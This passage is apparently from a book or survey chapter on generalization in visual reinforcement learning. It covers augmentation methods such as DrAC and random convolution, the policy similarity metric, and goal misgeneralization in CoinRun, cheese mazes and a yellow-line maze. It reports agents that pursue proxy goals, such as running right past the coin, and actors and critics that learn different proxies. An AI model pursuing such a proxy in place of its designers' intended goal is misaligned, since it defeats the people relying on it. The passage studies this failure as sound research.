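Q(f) is the average return the agent obtained after the last ten updates that used f. The second term is a bonus for edits that the algorithm has rarely tried, where t is the number of updates so far, N(f) is how often it has picked f, and c is 0.1. After each update the agent plays again, and the new return goes into the average. Only recent returns count because the agent keeps improving, so early returns would make an edit look worse than it is. In Dodgeball the algorithm soon settled on cropping. In Ninja the edits had similar effects at first, and the algorithm took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter.

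The bandit had no access to test levels, but it did as well as the version of DrAC whose augmentations the researchers chose by test performance.

The rule can detect edits that damage something the agent needs. In one variant of the corridor, the coin and the door always share a cell, at the left end in half of the levels and at the right end in the others. An agent that goes to that cell earns 0.81. Suppose one of the available edits blacks out both ends of the corridor. If the penalty takes full effect, the agent has to behave the same way wherever the coin is, so it finds the coin half the time and its average return falls to about 0.41. The bandit would soon stop choosing this edit. The rule would similarly detect an edit that flips the image without swapping "left" and "right".

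Now suppose the list also contains two edits, one that moves the picture of the door and one that moves the picture of the coin, both with the old action as the target. Moving the door teaches the agent to follow the coin, and moving the coin teaches it to follow the door. Either way the agent earns 0.81 in every training level, so the bandit can't use the returns to choose between the edits. It would probably alternate, and the agent would then receive contradictory targets for a picture with the coin on the left and the door on the right. If a few real levels separated the two objects, the returns would differ and the bandit could use that difference, but the agent could then also learn the goal directly from reward.

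Robots that take written instructions are a recent example of how uninformative a high score can be. In many of their datasets, each scene always comes with the same target object, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four such policies, which succeeded in at least 98% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks. When the researchers changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Simple classifiers could identify the new target from the networks' internal activity, so the networks had encoded the instruction, but it rarely determined what the robot did. A bandit that ranked training methods by success on the original tasks would have rated all four policies as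 nearly perfect.

### Backgrounds that correlate with reward

Raileanu and colleagues also tested DrAC on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance a pole, spin an object, walk or run. In the hardest setting, the simulator picks a video at the start of each episode and plays it behind the body. This creates spurious correlations between backgrounds and rewards. For instance, if the agent happens to do well in the episodes with one video and badly in those with another, the critic can learn to predict the return from the video.

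Such a background is a nuisance feature, because changing the video never changes which movement is best. It is also a potential proxy, because a network that relies on it can fit the training data. The red tape in the parcel warehouse was likewise both a nuisance feature and a potential proxy when the goal was to sort by weight. A feature's correlation with reward in training therefore doesn't show whether the agent should use it. Augmentation is safe in the DeepMind tasks because the designer knows that the reward depends on the body's movement and not on the video.

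With video backgrounds, the bandit version of DrAC outperformed both PPO and RAD on all four tasks, over five seeds. The most effective edit was again cropping, which shifts the whole image by up to 12 pixels and loses a strip at the edge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is harmless in such tasks because the robot is in the middle of the picture, so cropping removes only background. But most of the video remains visible, and the shift moves it together with the robot. Part of the benefit probably comes from making exact pixel patterns harder to memorize. Blending unrelated photographs into the image would more directly express the designer's belief that backgrounds are irrelevant.

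Researchers still use tests of this kind, often in harsher versions. In the version *StarWM* (2026) describes, the video replaces even the ground under the robot. Clips that play in their natural order are particularly hard to ignore, because some learning methods extract whatever changes smoothly over time, which includes the video.

Instead of relying on the designer's knowledge, we could use reward to determine what information the agent should keep. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) presents a method that compresses each image but must preserve all information that predicts reward. This protects the goal's position, which compressed representations often lose because the agent's actions do not affect it. However, the criterion would not separate the coin from the door in the original corridor, since both predict the reward equally well.

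### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

DrAC's agents were small networks that learned from 64-by-64-pixel images, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The underlying technique is still in general use. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera input, calls augmentation "a fundamental technique" and lists DrAC among the ways to enforce consistency. For depth cameras, it recommends edits that imitate real sensor flaws, such as noise that grows with distance.

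Newer methods also try to edit images more selectively. *VIGOR* (2026) describes one in which an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces altered images guided by saliency maps, which mark the most influential parts of a picture. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes another that finds the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive and edits only the rest. The designer then doesn't have to mark what matters, but the method may preserve a proxy. If an agent already heads for the door, the door's pixels are among the influential ones, so the method would leave them unchanged.

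Augmentation also has drawbacks. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that augmentation slows learning by enlarging the set of images the agent must learn to handle. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* adds that strong edits make value estimates noisier, which can destabilize training.

The most severe failures occurred in large robot models that combine vision, language and action. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) trained two of these models further with PPO, blending random photographs into the camera images. When the actor received the edited images, training collapsed and the success rate fell to almost zero. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that the edited images made the actor produce too many bad actions, so PPO cut off a large share of its updates. One would expect a similar failure from the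 ratio problem in RAD, but they did not test whether DrAC's policy penalty would fix it.

Giving the edited images only to the critic raised one model's average success under unfamiliar visual conditions from 73.9% to 81.7%. For the other model, blended photographs made no difference, but small shifts raised success from 66.0% to 76.0%. The actor benefited through better advantage estimates. All these runs were simulations on one family of tasks, with one training seed per configuration.

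Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, combine a penalty like DrAC's G_π with a term that DrAC lacks. They observe that task reward offers little guidance on whether a visual change is irrelevant or calls for different behaviour, so their method creates two altered versions of each image. The first has a new background and no distracting objects, and the penalty pushes the policy to act as it did on the original. In the second, the target object has moved or turned, and the added term rewards the policy, up to a limit, for changing its action probabilities. In simulation, success under unfamiliar visual conditions averaged 16.62 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO for one robot model and 9.10 points higher for another.

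The second term only requires the behaviour to change, so the agent still has to learn the right new action from reward. Both terms also require someone to identify the target first. Peng and colleagues swap the background but use the simulator's labels to preserve the pixels of the robot, the target object and the container it belongs in.

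## The jumping task with coloured obstacles: augmentation that erases the task

Backgrounds in Procgen never affect the rules, so changing them is safe, but whether colour matters depends on the game. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one colour augmentation on two versions of a small game. It almost tripled the agents' success on new levels in the original version, but cut their success to about a third in the version where colour matters.

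In the jumping task, a white block must cross the screen from left to right and jump over a grey obstacle. The agent has two actions, "right" and "jump", and a jump moves the block up and to the right. The agent earns 1 for every step and 100 for reaching the right-hand side, and the episode ends if the block touches the obstacle. The best run is a series of "right" moves with a single jump at exactly the correct distance from the obstacle.

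The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, which gives 286 levels. Agarwal and colleagues used 18 for training and the other 268 for testing. Floor height is a nuisance feature because it never changes how far from the obstacle the block should jump.

The agents learned by imitation. The researchers computed the best run for each training level and trained a network to choose the same actions from the pixels. Each run contains one jump, so the network had only 18 examples of when to jump. On the "wide" grid, where most test levels lie between training levels, agents with standard regularization solved 17.8% of the test levels, averaged over 100 runs. (The regularization consisted of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights.)

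### How random convolution scrambles colour

The augmentation was *random convolution*, which *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced to make agents robust to new visual styles. It passes each image through a single network layer with random weights. The red, green and blue values of each output pixel are random weighted sums of the values in a small block of input pixels. The algorithm draws new weights at every training iteration. The same weights apply everywhere in the image, so outlines largely survive and areas that shared a colour still match, but the colour becomes arbitrary.

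A simplified version of the augmentation, in which each output pixel depends only on the input pixel in the same place, shows why red and green become confused. This version has nine random weights, three for each input channel. It turns a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), into the red channel's three weights and a pure green pixel, (0, 1, 0), into the green channel's three. All nine weights come from the same distribution, so a purple obstacle in the edited image is as likely to come from a red original as from a green one.

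Random convolution is useful when colour is misleading. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It got 40.3% right, which is worse than guessing. Random convolution raised accuracy to 84.4%, compared with 70.9% for greyscale images and 43.5% for milder changes of brightness, contrast and saturation.

Random convolution also helped in the original jumping task, where the obstacle is always grey, so scrambling its colour removes no information the agent needs. Agents solved 50.7% of the test levels, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

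### Red obstacles and green obstacles

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the rules so that the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. They trained each agent on 18 levels of each colour. The table gives the percentage of test levels solved on the wide grid, again averaged over 100 runs. Policy similarity embeddings are the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Method | Original game | Red obstacles | Green obstacles |
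|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 6.2 | 99.6 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 37.9 | 100.0 |
| Random convolution and embeddings | 87.0 | 29.8 | 99.6 |

The green levels are easy, since an agent that always moves right solves all of them. The red levels are as hard as the original game, and random convolution did worse on them than standard regularization. Adding random convolution to the embeddings raised the score by 53 points in the original game but lowered it by 8 on the red levels.

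The cause is a conflict between training examples. At the distance where the agent should jump over a red obstacle, the target action is "jump" if the obstacle is red and "right" if it is green. Random convolution scrambles the colours, so the network receives indistinguishable images with opposite targets. Everywhere else the target is "right", which probably explains why the agents learned to run into obstacles of both colours.

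However, they were not completely colour-blind. A policy that could not detect colour would act identically in two levels that differ only in obstacle colour, so it could solve at most one of them. The percentages of red and green levels it solved could then add up to at most 100, but those for random convolution add up to 105.8.

Lee and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure for tasks in which good and bad objects have the same shape but different colours. They also argued that it need not occur if the objects also differ in some other way. To test this, they modified the platform game CoinRun so that the agent had to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones. Agents trained with random convolution did well, which Lee and colleagues attribute to other features that distinguish the coins, such as their location.

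But this success came from using location as a proxy for colour. The map was the same in every level and only the background changed, so "collect the gold coins" and "collect the coins in these places" required the same behaviour. Random convolution made colour hard to use, which left location as the easier solution. If the gold and silver coins had swapped places, an agent that relied on location would have collected the silver ones.

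Some tasks that depend on colour are safer. If an agent has to match coloured keys to doors of the same colour, the pairs still match after the edit, as Lee and colleagues point out. They also suggest leaving more of the training images unedited in difficult cases. (Their default was 10%.)

### The policy similarity metric

Agarwal and colleagues' own method does not require the designer to declare any feature irrelevant. It works out which states are equivalent from what the agent should do in them. The *policy similarity metric* measures how much the best behaviour differs between two states, now and later. In a game without chance events, the distance between states x and y is

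d(x, y) = D(x, y) + γ d(x′, y′).

D(x, y) is 0 if the best action is the same in both states and 1 if it is different. x′ and y′ are the states that follow x and y after the best action in each, and γ is the discount factor. If the next state is partly random, the second term compares the two sets of possible next states, matched as closely as possible.

Suppose that the block is two steps away from having to jump over a red obstacle, and let γ be 0.9. The best actions are right, right, jump, and then right until the end. We can compare this state with three others:

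- **A red obstacle in another place, on a higher floor, also two steps before the jump.** The best actions are the same throughout, so the distance is 0.
- **A green obstacle at the same distance.** The best actions are all "right". They differ only at the third action, so the distance is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.
- **A red obstacle one step further away.** The jump comes at the fourth action instead of the third, so both of these actions differ, and the distance is 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 1.54.

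The metric therefore ignores floor height but distinguishes red obstacles from green ones, even before the agent has to act differently. This distinction comes only from the demonstrations, in which the block jumps over red obstacles and runs into green ones.

The *policy similarity embeddings* build this metric into the network as follows:

1. The algorithm takes the best runs from two training levels and computes the distance between every pair of states, working backwards from the end.
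2. It converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d/0.01). A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, and a distance of 0.81 gives practically 0.
3. For each state in one level, it finds the most similar state in the other. An additional training objective pulls the network's internal representations of these two states together and pushes the representations of dissimilar states apart.
4. The network learns to imitate the best actions at the same time, using these representations.

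Agarwal and colleagues prove that the metric limits how badly a policy can transfer. If an agent handles each state in a new level by copying the best action from the closest state in a familiar level, its total discounted disagreement with the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and the closest familiar state. If that distance is 0, the copied policy is optimal. Computing the distance requires the best policy for the new level, so this method is impractical and the network has to learn representations that generalize instead.

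The choice of metric strongly affects performance. Bisimulation metrics, an older family, compare the rewards that follow from two states instead of the actions. In the jumping task, every step earns 1 until the large reward at the end, so these metrics match states that are equally far from the start, wherever the obstacle is. When Agarwal and colleagues used a bisimulation metric in the same training procedure with random convolution, success in the original game fell from 87.0% to 23.1%.

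The metric doesn't require perfect demonstrations. The embeddings remained almost as good when the policy used to compute the metric took the wrong action 40% of the time, although the agent still imitated the best actions. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots with videos playing in the background, where they had no optimal policies and used previously trained ones. They trained with two videos and tested with 30 new ones. In all six tasks, the embeddings gave a higher average score than continued training from the same starting policies, for example 829 compared with 709 in walking.

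### When two goals prescribe the same actions

The metric depends on the goal only through the best actions. If two goals have the same best actions in every training state, they produce the same distances, so the metric cannot distinguish between them. This is true of the coin and the door in the original corridor.

The coloured jumping task avoids the problem because its training levels include both colours on the same grid of positions and heights. If instead every red obstacle stood on a high floor and every green one on a low floor, "jump if the obstacle is red" and "jump if the floor is high" would both fit all the demonstrations. The metric would correctly separate the two groups of states, but it would not indicate which feature made them different. Random convolution would favour the floor-height rule, which would be wrong if the designer meant colour.

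If the metric uses a trained policy instead of an optimal one, and that policy already pursues a proxy goal, the metric will treat states as equivalent whenever the proxy goal requires the same actions in them.

Another experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how much can depend on inductive bias even when the metric works well. In a simple control problem, the agent observed a compact, reliable description of the state together with 500 to 10,000 distractors. The distractors were copies of the same information, ten times as large and scrambled differently in each environment. Within any single environment, a policy could perform equally well by reading the state from the compact description, the distractors or a blend of the two.

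The agents trained in two environments and were then tested with new scramblings. One agent learned to give matching representations to states with almost no distance between them, and its cost was within 0.03 of the lowest possible. Three other methods had costs at least 24.8 above the minimum.

However, the matching alone does not guarantee this result, because it requires only that the distractors contribute the same amount to the representation in both training environments, and that amount need not be zero. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent makes that amount zero because it tends to find simple solutions when the initial weights are small. This held in their experiments.

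### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Ilse and colleagues express as a formula their condition that editing a photograph must give the same result as changing the scene. In their example of cows and camels, the country where someone takes a photograph influences both the animal and the landscape, which is why the two are correlated. Write h_y for the features that come from the animal, h_d for those that come from the landscape, and f for the process that turns them into an image. An augmentation is sound if

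aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Here do(h_d) means an intervention that sets the landscape features at random before anyone takes the photograph.

In the jumping task, the scene determines the correct action, whereas in the photographs the animal determines part of the scene. The same requirement applies despite this difference in causal direction. Random convolution imitates repainting the obstacle, which leaves the correct action unchanged in the original game. In the coloured game, repainting a red obstacle green changes the correct action from "jump" to "right", but the edited example keeps the target "jump".

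Choosing an edit therefore requires prior causal knowledge. Ilse and colleagues tested their approach on images of handwritten digits labelled low or high. A digit's shape agreed with the label in only 75% of the images, because the creators of the dataset had deliberately changed a quarter of the labels. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images from one training source and 90% from the other, but only 10% of the test images.

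Ordinary training produced a classifier that used colour and scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. With random changes of hue and small shifts, the scores were 72.1% and 74.1%. Ignoring colour lowered training accuracy, and it raised test accuracy only because the relation between colour and label was reversed in the test.

Ilse and colleagues' selection procedure chose these edits on very weak evidence. For all ten candidate edits, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the source was between 50.0% and 50.4%, close to chance for two sources. Hue changes scored better than rotation by about 0.002 percentage points.

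Applying every available edit is also risky. When Ilse and colleagues used all ten at once, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.4% on the coloured digits, and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. An edit can preserve the label and still remove useful information. Rotating a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, but rotation alone seriously reduced accuracy on the mixed set, because animals in pictures are usually upright and the classifier had been using this.

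An imperfect edit can also be better than none. In a synthetic test with five misleading and five useful features, scrambling at least three of the misleading ones reduced error, even when the edit also damaged some useful ones.

### Sparing the pixels that matter

Random convolution changes every pixel, but more selective methods leave the parts of the image that matter unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to identify those parts. One is to have a person mark them, as in EXPAND, where the algorithm then alters only the rest of the image. The other is to get this information from the agent.

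Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, took the second approach with task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA). For each location in the image, the algorithm blurs a small area and measures

K = change in the policy's output / change in the image.

A high K means the policy is sensitive to that part of the image. The algorithm keeps the original pixels wherever K is at least average and applies a strong edit, such as random convolution, to the rest. To save time, it calculates K only at every fifth pixel.

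On five simulated control tasks, each with two kinds of visual change, TLDA obtained the best score in seven of the ten cases. In the walking task with a video background, TLDA with random convolution achieved an average return of 873, compared with 612 for an earlier method that applies the same augmentation to the whole image. Preserving random patches instead of sensitive ones hurt performance in some tasks, so the benefit came from choosing which pixels to preserve. The gains were less impressive in a driving simulator, where TLDA raised the share of successful drives in four kinds of unfamiliar weather from 1.2–8.8% to 7.6–18%.

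Like other methods that spare influential pixels, TLDA can preserve a misleading feature if the policy already relies on it. When Yuan and colleagues calculated K for agents trained with the earlier method, the sensitive areas included the bright background video, so TLDA would have protected the video if it had started from one of those agents.

In the coloured jumping task, TLDA might prevent the failure of random convolution. Once the agent reacted to the obstacle at all, the obstacle's pixels would probably be among the sensitive ones, so TLDA would leave them red or green. But protecting an object's pixels preserves both its colour and its shape. If both fit the reward, as in the yellow line maze, the agent can still use either.

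## CoinRun: many level layouts, one coin position

In the corridor, the coin and the painted door shared a cell, so no amount of ordinary training could show which of them mattered. CoinRun, a well-known benchmark, has the same property. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this two-dimensional platform game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not practised. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind monsters, buzzsaws and pits. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Each random seed produces a different layout, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited, but the coin is always at the end.

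### What a high score measures

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. To narrow this gap, they trained agents on a fixed set of 500 levels and covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, a variant of the Cutout augmentation. This improved the test score, as did two standard techniques from image classification. Combining all three was only slightly better than using one.

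Agents trained on more CoinRun levels did much better on levels they had not seen. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), a study of what a CoinRun network detects, reports that two agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels. With 100,000 training levels, both figures were above 99%.

These test levels had new layouts but reused the artwork from training. Lee and colleagues changed the artwork too, training agents on 500 levels that used half of the game's backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles, and testing them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Agents trained with Cutout collected the coin in 39.8% of the test levels, while agents trained with random convolution, which scrambles the colours of each image, collected it in 58.7%.

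A smaller experiment varied only the background. The agents trained on one layout with one background, where all of them succeeded at least 95% of the time, and were then tested on the same layout with other backgrounds.

| Augmentation in training | Success with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6 |
| Greyscale | 26.9 |
| Inverted colours | 37.5 |
| Cutout | 41.9 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 43.1 |
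| Random convolution | 76.7 |
| Random convolution with a matching penalty | 78.1 |

The matching penalty pushes the network towards the same internal features for the original and the scrambled image. To check whether it had this effect, Lee and colleagues took recordings of people playing the level with different backgrounds. For each frame of one recording, they found the frame of another that the network represented most similarly, then found that frame's closest match in the first recording. If the network ignores the background, the second match should be the original frame or one next to it. This happened for 18.9% of frames without augmentation and 67.8% with random convolution and the penalty, so the agents trained with both had become much less sensitive to the background, a nuisance feature.

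These figures don't distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that runs right and dodges obstacles, because both would collect the coin in the same levels. A success rate of 58.7% means only that the agent reached the end of 58.7% of the levels.

Random convolution could not have shown whether the goal was to reach the coin or to run right, for the same reason that recolouring could not identify the goal in the corridor. Cutout might even slightly favour running right, because an agent that runs right still earns the reward when a rectangle hides the coin.

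### Testing with the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues that adopted the term "goal misgeneralization". They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often jumped over it and continued to the end of the level.

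Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent behaved the same way. Their recordings, published as *CoinRun videos*, show that reaching the end wall does not finish a level, so the agent stays in the game without the coin until time runs out, and it gets no reward.

The same game can also produce an ordinary capability failure. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues compare the moved-coin test with one that changes the contrast of the agent's images. The coin stays in its old place and the best actions are the same, but the agent can no longer play properly. Augmentation is a sensible remedy here because a designer can safely treat contrast as irrelevant.

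An agent that runs through the whole level will touch some coins that happen to be in its path, so a reward above zero does not prove that it was looking for them. Making the coin invisible gives a baseline for an agent that ignores coins, because the agent can then collect a coin only by accident. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained with a fixed coin did slightly better than this baseline, so it may have responded to the coin a little. In Shah and colleagues' replication, which averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes, the rewards with visible and invisible coins were nearly identical.

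*Understanding RL Vision* provides a useful comparison, although from a different network. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share of levels that the agent failed because of them from 0.37% to 32.2%, so the network evidently relied on seeing them. Hiding an object that an agent uses should have a large effect, but hiding the coin had almost none.

The baseline also helps fill a gap in the definition of goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but never specify how low the reward has to be to count as misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the baseline is a natural reference point. If an agent scores about as well with the coin invisible as with it visible, its reward is low in the relevant sense, however many coins it collects.

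### Random coins in 2% of training levels

Koch and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They tested every agent in levels where the coin was always placed at random. The agent trained with 2% missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as the agent trained with 0%. Higher percentages reduced this failure further.

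This is a large effect for a small change. In the corridor with the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that had settled on going right would almost never discover the coin, which lay behind it. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left, so the coin is always somewhere ahead, and running right brings the agent close to it. A slightly different jump is then often enough to pick up the coin by accident, which rewards the agent for touching coins early in the level. This probably explains part of the difference between the two environments, though the experiment did not test this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined training shares below 2% in mazes.

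An agent can also miss the coin because it dies or gets stuck, which is not evidence about its goal. Koch and colleagues therefore counted these cases separately, as capability failures, and counted an objective failure only if the agent reached the end of the level without the coin. In the 2021 version, both counts came from levels with randomly placed coins. Agents died or got stuck on these levels somewhat more often as the share of randomly placed coins in training rose, so part of the decline in objective failures might be due to agents not reaching the end.

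The 2022 paper changed the procedure by counting deaths and stuck agents in levels like those used in training, and goal misgeneralization in levels with the coin moved. The first count therefore measures how well the agent plays the game it practised, unaffected by the new coin positions. But the two percentages come from different sets of levels, so we can't add them to account for every missed coin.

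### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

"Run to the end of the level" is still ambiguous. The agent's goal might be to reach the end wall or just to go right. During training, both goals produce the same behavior because the coin is at the wall and touching it ends the episode. The agent never encounters the wall without a coin, or anything beyond the wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested PPO's actor, which chooses the actions, separately from its critic, which estimates the return. To test the critic, they compared its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. A critic that had learned that the reward comes from the coin would give a high estimate whenever a coin was within easy reach, and a low one at the end of a level with no coin. PPO's critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than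 anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also computed which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence, because a coin that is less influential than the wall could still matter somewhat.

To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. If the actor were trying to reach the situation that the critic valued most, it would stop at the wall or turn back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had a 5% chance of stopping each time, the probability of it going through all 114 times would be about 0.3%. In the episode they plot as typical, the critic's estimate peaks just before the agent enters the wall, but the agent keeps going.

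The actor had therefore learned "move right" and the critic had learned "get to the wall", although both had received the same rewards for coins. These goals correspond to "go right" and "go to the door" in the corridor example. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor and critic can disagree because the actor does not use the critic's estimates when it chooses an action. Those estimates only influence training, where they help determine which past actions to reinforce. In ordinary levels, moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall, so training with the critic's estimates did not teach the actor to distinguish moving right from reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. It would also be risky to infer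 an agent's goal from its critic. Someone who did so here would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

### Detecting a coin and pursuing it

An agent that ignores the coin might still detect it. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a network in which one internal feature responds to coins and raises the critic's estimate of the chance of success. In one case, the network falsely detected a coin in a yellowish-brown curve in the background, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Lee and colleagues also found that their agents' networks responded strongly to coins and obstacles in familiar levels.

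The network from *Understanding RL Vision* also runs past the coin to the end of the level when the coin is somewhere else, so its coin detector doesn't show that the coin was its goal. In training, a coin in view meant that the end was near, so detecting coins helped predict reward even if the coin played no part in choosing where to go. The curve that the network misidentified as a coin was next to a wall, where a coin would normally be.

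In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level ask for help when it was unsure what to do. The help came from a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent rarely asked for help when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level, even though it had never been in this situation before. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking when unsure still improved its results, but asking at random moments worked better, presumably because some of the help then arrived early enough.

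To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to call for help, this time using levels with moved coins. The one that received the game image called for help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the first agent's internal features, taken from the layer just before its output. It called for help in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that these features do not represent the coin.

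This does not necessarily contradict *Understanding RL Vision*, which found its coin feature in the third of five image-processing layers. A network may detect the coin early and discard that information before choosing an action. The networks also differed in design and training. Either way, if an agent's final features leave out the coin, they cannot be used to detect that the coin is in an unusual place.

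### How far the coin or the cheese must spread

Shah and colleagues tried moving the coin a short distance in many levels, instead of anywhere in a few. They varied how much of the level's right-hand side could contain the coin during training, in steps of 10% of the level's length. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was in the test levels, even far to the left of where it had appeared in training.

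With these settings, the coin was equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, so a third of the training levels still had it at the very end. The agent could no longer rely on running to the wall, since it would miss some of the coins on the way.

Still, the training levels did not rule out every proxy. A policy that ran right for the first 80% of the level, ignoring everything on the way, and only then looked for a coin would have earned just as much in training but failed the test. The agent learned the more general rule because of its inductive bias, which had favoured the wrong goal when the coin was fixed and now favoured the right one. The result is good evidence that a narrow spread of coin positions was enough for this agent and this game.

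Learning the wrong goal was harder to prevent in mazes than in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right-hand corner of a randomly generated maze. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 (the corner alone) to 16. The agents still went to the corner unless the region was large.

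The shape of the levels may explain the contrast with CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that heads right and reacts to nearby coins will reach most coins, wherever they are placed. In a maze, the route to the corner may not pass near the cheese. If training places the cheese within a small or medium region, an agent can do well by going to the corner and searching there, but it will miss cheese at the other end of the maze. To stop heading for the corner first, it has to choose a different route from the first junction, and only a wide spread of cheese positions makes this necessary often enough.

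### Why new layouts and new scenery did not help

CoinRun's training set is diverse by the usual standards, with 100,000 layouts that combine platforms, enemies and backgrounds in many ways. But none of these is a distinguishing level, because going to the end is always also the best way to get the coin. Adding more layouts like these would not help, just as new conveyor layouts would not have helped the parcel machine.

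Training on varied layouts did teach the agent to run, jump and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen. Koch and colleagues regard this as a precondition for the failure they demonstrated. An agent trained on only 100 levels may memorize them. In *Understanding RL Vision*, one such agent seemed to have memorized how many steps remained in each level, relying on irrelevant background objects. Such an agent would often fail in a new level before its goal made any difference. An agent that navigates better will more reliably reach the end of the level and leave the coin behind.

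The training levels did not vary the coin's position relative to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of variation from the diversity that procedural generation normally supplies. A few levels with the coin elsewhere were more useful than a great many with it at the end. Cobbe and colleagues had already built a game with this kind of variation, a harder variant called CoinRun-Platforms. It scatters several coins at random across each level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them all, so an agent that only ran right would miss many of them. However, they used the variant as a second test of overfitting, not to test the agents' goals.

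The relation that stays fixed in training can be much less obvious than the position of a coin. In another game that Koch and colleagues tested, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. The training mazes varied but always had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Few designers inspecting the training mazes would have thought to randomize the ratio of keys to chests.

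Moving the coin during training is an easy fix once someone suspects that the agent is running to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues consider it harder to form that suspicion, because designers would have to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, and any training environment has countless features that never change. Moving the coin also requires a reward function that can score the new levels. A later method called ACE tries to do without one by using unlabelled examples of those levels.

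## The yellow line maze: when colour and shape both fit the reward

The CoinRun agent learned to head for a position when its designers wanted it to reach an object. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the goal object is placed at random in every level, so position cannot explain the agent's behaviour. The candidate goals are the object's colour and its shape.

The agent controls a mouse in a randomly generated maze that contains a yellow diagonal line. Reaching the line earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. "Go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" therefore earn the same reward in every training level. The test levels contain a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent has to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

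The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding levels where it had to cross the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise navigated well. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wants the agent to reach lines, but correct behaviour if the designer wants it to reach yellow objects.

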